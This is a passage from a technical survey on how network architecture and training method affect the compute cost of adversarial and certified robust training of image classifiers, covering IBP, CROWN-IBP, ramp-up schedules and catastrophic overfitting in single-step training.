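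Tests can catch such errors. Boissin and colleagues compute how much each layer stretches its input on 8 by 8 images, where the border makes up a large part of the map. They also check that the library rejects the layer shapes that Achour and colleagues proved impossible.

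## How architecture changes the time robust training takes

The padding mode can slow down a single convolution, but depth, width and the training method affect the total time far more. That total is roughly a product:

time per pass × passes per update × updates per epoch × epochs × training runs.

A pass here means one forward and one backward computation over a batch of images. Architecture directly determines the time per pass. The number of passes per update depends mainly on the training method. Ordinary training uses one, and PGD-10 uses about 11. With 50,000 training images and batches of 128, an epoch has 391 updates. Architecture can also affect the number of epochs, because a network with very loose bounds needs a slow start, and the number of runs, because each architecture needs its own settings.

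### Operations in adversarial training

Suppose we train WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 for 100 epochs. The network needs 5.2 billion operations for one forward pass over one picture. The backward pass computes gradients for the layer inputs and for the weights, each of which takes about as much work as the forward pass, so a forward and backward pass together count as three forward passes. The total is

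50,000 pictures × 100 epochs × 11 passes × 3 × 5.2 billion ≈ 8.6 × 10¹⁷ operations.

WRN-70-16 uses 38.8 billion operations per forward pass and needs about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. A GPU that sustained 10¹⁴ operations per second would take 2.4 hours for the smaller network and 18 hours for WRN-70-16.

These figures count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Counting them separately would double both totals. The estimate is too high for an efficient program, which can skip the weight gradients in the ten attack steps because those steps only need gradients for the image. This reduces the work per update from 33 forward passes to 23.

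The most robust networks need far more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-94-16 took more than 10²¹ operations.

### Operations and hours on a GPU

A GPU does thousands of operations at once, but it can't start a layer until the previous one has finished. Extra channels add work within a layer, which the GPU can spread over processors that would otherwise be idle, while extra layers add steps that have to run one after another. Two networks with the same FLOPs can therefore take different times to train.

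Kaulen and colleagues show how much architecture can change training time. They ran the same tuning search, with 300 trials of 160 epochs each, for five architectures on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The table gives the hours on one H100 GPU and the operation counts for one forward pass, calculated from the layer sizes.

| Network | Operations | IBP | MTL-IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN5 | 20 million | 63 h | 114 h | 135 h |
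| Narrow CNN7 | 42 million | 75 h | 182 h | 211 h |
| CNN7 | 151 million | 96 h | 237 h | 318 h |
| CNN9 | 226 million | 141 h | 340 h | 435 h |
| Wide CNN7 | 566 million | 164 h | 409 h | 624 h |

CNN9 has two more convolutions than CNN7. It needs 1.5 times as many operations, and its search with IBP took 1.5 times as long. The wide CNN7 has twice the channels and needs 3.8 times as many operations, but its search took only 1.7 times as long. Halving the channels removed 72% of the operations but saved only 21% of the time, so the narrow network probably used far less than the GPU's full capacity.

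The hours also include the time spent checking each trained network with incomplete verifiers, and the trials differed in settings such as the number of attack steps. IBP uses no attack, so its column is the best one for comparing architectures.

Widening a network adds more time once the GPU is fully used. CROWN-IBP gives the GPU more parallel work than IBP even before widening, because in this experiment it computes linear bounds for all ten class scores. Doubling the width multiplied its search time by 2.0, compared with 1.7 for IBP. WRN-28-10 needs about 35 times as many operations per image as CNN7, so widening it probably increases the time almost in proportion to the number of operations.

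Larger batches also make fuller use of the GPU. For this reason, Kaulen and colleagues used batches of 512 instead of the 128 used in earlier work on CIFAR-10, even though larger batches had reduced accuracy in their preliminary tests.

### The cost of computing bounds

Mao and colleagues estimate in CTBENCH that IBP takes twice as much computation as ordinary training, because it passes two numbers per neuron through the network instead of one. They estimate that CROWN-IBP with loss fusion takes four times as much. For an attack with M steps, adversarial training takes M + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, and SABR and MTL-IBP take M + 2 times as much.

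The table gives the seconds per epoch that Shi and colleagues measured on one RTX 2080 Ti, an older GPU. The CROWN-IBP times are for training with loss fusion, during the phase that computes linear bounds.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary | IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CNN7 | 30 | 55 | 79 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide residual network | 44 | 115 | 171 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNeXt | 39 | 103 | 183 |
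| TinyImageNet | CNN7 | 282 | 431 | 664 |
| TinyImageNet | Wide residual network | 270 | 400 | 592 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNeXt | 197 | 431 | 883 |

IBP took 1.5 to 2.7 times as long as ordinary training, depending on the network and dataset. A network that is fast in ordinary training can be slow to train with bounds. ResNeXt was faster than CNN7 in ordinary training on TinyImageNet but no faster with IBP, and it was the slowest network with CROWN-IBP.

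The time an IBP epoch takes grows with network size as it does in ordinary training. The number of operations grows in proportion to the number of layers and about quadruples when the number of channels doubles. The number of classes hardly matters, since it changes only the last layer. An IBP epoch for CNN7 took 7.9 times as long on TinyImageNet as on CIFAR-10, about what one would expect from twice as many images with four times as many pixels each.

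Without loss fusion, the linear part of CROWN-IBP's computation is about 20 times as large with 200 classes as with ten. Shi and colleagues found that, with loss fusion, CROWN-IBP took 1.4 times as long as IBP for CNN7 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 times as long on TinyImageNet.

The older linear-relaxation training of Wong and colleagues takes much more computation because it also computes linear bounds for the hidden neurons. CNN7 has about 230,000 hidden neurons on CIFAR-10, and bounding them separately would take one backward calculation for each. Doubling the width would double the number of calculations and make each one slower. In 2018, Wong and colleagues replaced these per-neuron calculations with a fixed number of random projections, so the number of calculations no longer grew with width. Each layer still needs its own bounds, which depend on all the layers before it, so the computation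 grows roughly with the square of the depth.

Training with a Lipschitz bound requires no attacks or intervals. In GloRo, each update adds only the calculation of the layer constants to an ordinary pass. These constants depend on the weights, not the images, so GloRo calculates them once per batch. Orthogonal layers can take longer to train. SOC's extra convolutions multiply the computation in every layer, so each added layer increases training time by more than an ordinary convolutional layer would.

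### Why the radius has to increase gradually

Certified training usually starts with a warm-up of at most a few epochs on unmodified images. The perturbation radius then grows from zero to its target during a ramp-up phase. (Shi and colleagues call both phases warm-up.) The network trains at the full radius for the remaining epochs.

Without a ramp-up, the first updates would have to reduce a very large loss. Under Xavier initialization, a common way to set random starting weights, a layer with n inputs multiplies the width of the interval bounds by about √n/4. The first dense layer of CNN7 has 32,768 inputs, so it multiplies the width by about 45. The easiest way for training to narrow the bounds is to switch neurons off, but if it switches off too many, the network can no longer tell the classes apart.

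At a very small radius, the IBP loss is close to the ordinary loss, so the network can learn to classify first. As the radius grows, training adjusts the weights to keep the intervals small. Shi and colleagues describe a long ramp-up as a time-consuming way to find better starting weights for training at the full radius.

"Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup" shortened the ramp-up of the perturbation radius by using smaller initial network weights, batch normalisation before every ReLU, and two extra loss terms, one for tight bounds and one for balanced ReLUs. The coefficients of both terms fall to zero as the radius reaches its target.

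The table shows the effect for CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The earlier networks differed slightly. Training them took four GPUs, so the table gives total GPU-hours.

| Training | Epochs | GPU-hours | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (2018) | 3,200 | 45 | 31.6% |
| CROWN-IBP without loss fusion (2020) | 3,200 | 101 | 33.1% |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion (2020) | 2,000 | 58 | 33.4% |
| Shi and colleagues (2021) | 160 | 2.6 | 34.4% |

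An epoch took about 51 GPU-seconds with the 2018 method and about 59 with the 2021 method, so the saving came entirely from needing fewer epochs. The 2021 schedule had one epoch of warm-up, 80 of ramp-up and 79 at the full radius.

Batch normalisation accounts for much of the improvement. With the 160-epoch schedule, adding it to every layer raised the certified accuracy of plain IBP from 30.6% to 33.0%, which is more than the 2018 network reached in 3,200 epochs. The new starting weights did not help on their own, at 32.4%, but together with the two loss terms they raised the result to 34.4%. Shortening the schedule to 70 epochs, including 20 of ramp-up, lowered it to 31.2%.

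Batch normalisation also left fewer neurons inactive. In a separate test that included the other improvements, the share of ReLUs that were inactive for every permitted change to the image was 91% without batch normalisation and 76% with it.

Later work has kept schedules of about this length. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues trained for 160 epochs at 2/255 and 240 at 8/255, with ramp-up taking half the epochs in each case. Kaulen and colleagues let their search choose the length and found that SABR did better with longer ramp-ups than usual on CIFAR-10 and shorter ones on TinyImageNet.

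A deeper network may need a longer ramp-up because its intervals start out wider. Shi and colleagues report that their starting weights help deep networks more, which fits this explanation. De Palma and colleagues could not train PreActResNet-18 with IBP alone. They attributed the instability to the network's depth, the missing ramp-up and the lack of gradient clipping (a limit on the size of each update). Kaulen and colleagues trained all five of their architectures for 160 epochs, so their training times do not show how many epochs each one needs.

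### Complete runs and tuning

The next table gives the hours needed to train one CNN7, converted from the rounded figures in CTBENCH. Mao and colleagues used an RTX 2080 Ti for the middle column and a newer L4 GPU for the other two, so only times within a column are comparable.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8 h | 18 h | 28 h |
| IBP | 3 h | 3 h | 19 h |
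| CROWN-IBP | 8 h | 6 h | 56 h |
| SABR | 7 h | 11 h | 31 h |
| MTL-IBP | 10 h | 6 h | 42 h |

Certified training can be faster than adversarial training. At a radius of 8/255, training with PGD took almost six times as long as training with IBP. Mao and colleagues ran each PGD attack three times from different starting points, with ten steps each time, so each update took 31 passes, compared with two for IBP. That is more than 15 times as many passes, so the number of passes is only a rough guide to training time. MTL-IBP was faster than SABR at this radius because it used a one-step attack.

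Training CNN7 with IBP took 96 hours on the H100, or about 19 minutes per network if that total covers all 300 trials. Training the wide CNN7 took an average of 33 minutes with IBP and 82 minutes with MTL-IBP.

Tuning multiplies these training times. Kaulen and colleagues' searches for the five architectures and four training methods took about 4,800 GPU-hours in total, or 200 days on one GPU, not counting complete verification. The wide CNN7 accounted for a third of this. Half the trials were usually enough to approximate the final Pareto front well, but important improvements sometimes appeared only in the last quarter of the search.

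Reusing the settings found for one architecture on another saves hundreds of hours but can put the second architecture at a disadvantage, as it did for wide networks trained with an unsuitable λ.

### Single-step training and its sudden failure

Replacing PGD-10 with a single-step attack reduces adversarial training from 11 passes per update to two. In the example above, WRN-70-16 would then need about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, only a third more than WRN-28-10 needs with PGD-10. If single-step training worked reliably, researchers could use the saved compute to train a much larger network.

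The simplest version of adversarial training uses FGSM, which takes a single full-radius step. During this training, the network can suddenly lose almost all its robustness to multi-step attacks while remaining very robust to FGSM, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. For example, suppose the loss along the attack's direction is 4t(1 − t), where t is the fraction of the full step. The loss rises at t = 0, so FGSM steps to t = 1, where the loss is zero again. An attack with smaller steps finds the maximum of 1 at t = 0.5. Training can therefore make a network resist FGSM by curving its loss this way, without making it robust.

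When De Palma and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, its robustness collapsed about halfway through 30 epochs at a radius of 8/255, and by the third epoch at 24/255. N-FGSM (2022) delays the failure without extra computation. It adds random noise of up to twice the radius, then takes the FGSM step without clipping the result to the permitted box.

N-FGSM still failed on some networks at large radii. PreActResNet-18 and CNN-7 failed on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 24/255 with the same 30-epoch schedule, but CNN-5 did not. PreActResNet-18 also failed in some runs on CIFAR-100 at 20/255, while CNN-7 trained normally.

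This pattern suggests that deeper networks are more vulnerable to catastrophic overfitting, but the comparison does not isolate depth. CNN-5 also has fewer weights than CNN-7 and smaller feature maps before its first dense layer, and PreActResNet-18 has skip connections and more channels. De Palma and colleagues did not vary width separately, so their results don't show whether widening a network makes catastrophic overfitting more likely. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed in 2020 that it can occur even in a network with a single convolutional layer and few filters.

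The radius and the dataset matter at least as much as the architecture. Trained with N-FGSM on a 160-epoch schedule, CNN-7 reached 37.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, slightly more than with PGD-5, which takes three times as many passes. At 16/255 some runs failed and the average fell to 7.1%, and at 24/255 it was 0.2%. PreActResNet-18 trained without failure on SVHN at 12/255, the largest radius tested on that dataset.

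Interval bounds can prevent the failure. De Palma and colleagues combined N-FGSM with Exp-IBP, and the combination took slightly less time per epoch than PGD-5. They also designed ForwAbs, a penalty that is faster to compute. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, leaves out the ReLUs and passes the width of the input box through the resulting network once. The sum of the outputs is at least as large as the total width of the IBP bounds, so adding it to the loss keeps those bounds from growing. ForwAbs added little to the training time of N-FGSM.

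The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 24/255 after 30 epochs. The first two columns use single-step attacks.

| Network | ForwAbs | Exp-IBP | PGD-5 | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 12.9% | 13.7% | 12.4% | 15.8% |
| CNN-7 | 15.0% | 14.5% | 13.3% | 16.0% |
| CNN-5 | 14.4% | 15.3% | 12.9% | 15.3% |

Both methods did better than PGD-5 on all three networks. Exp-IBP matched PGD-10 only on CNN-5, whose intervals are the smallest at the start of training. With the 160-epoch schedule, even plain IBP took less time than PGD-10 on CNN-7 and reached a higher robust accuracy at 24/255 (16.7% compared with 15.1%).

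However, the bounds lower clean accuracy, which in that last comparison was 23.5% with IBP and 40.0% with PGD-10. On CIFAR-100 with CNN-7, the bound-based methods trained faster than PGD-5 and PGD-10 but had lower clean accuracy and were less robust.
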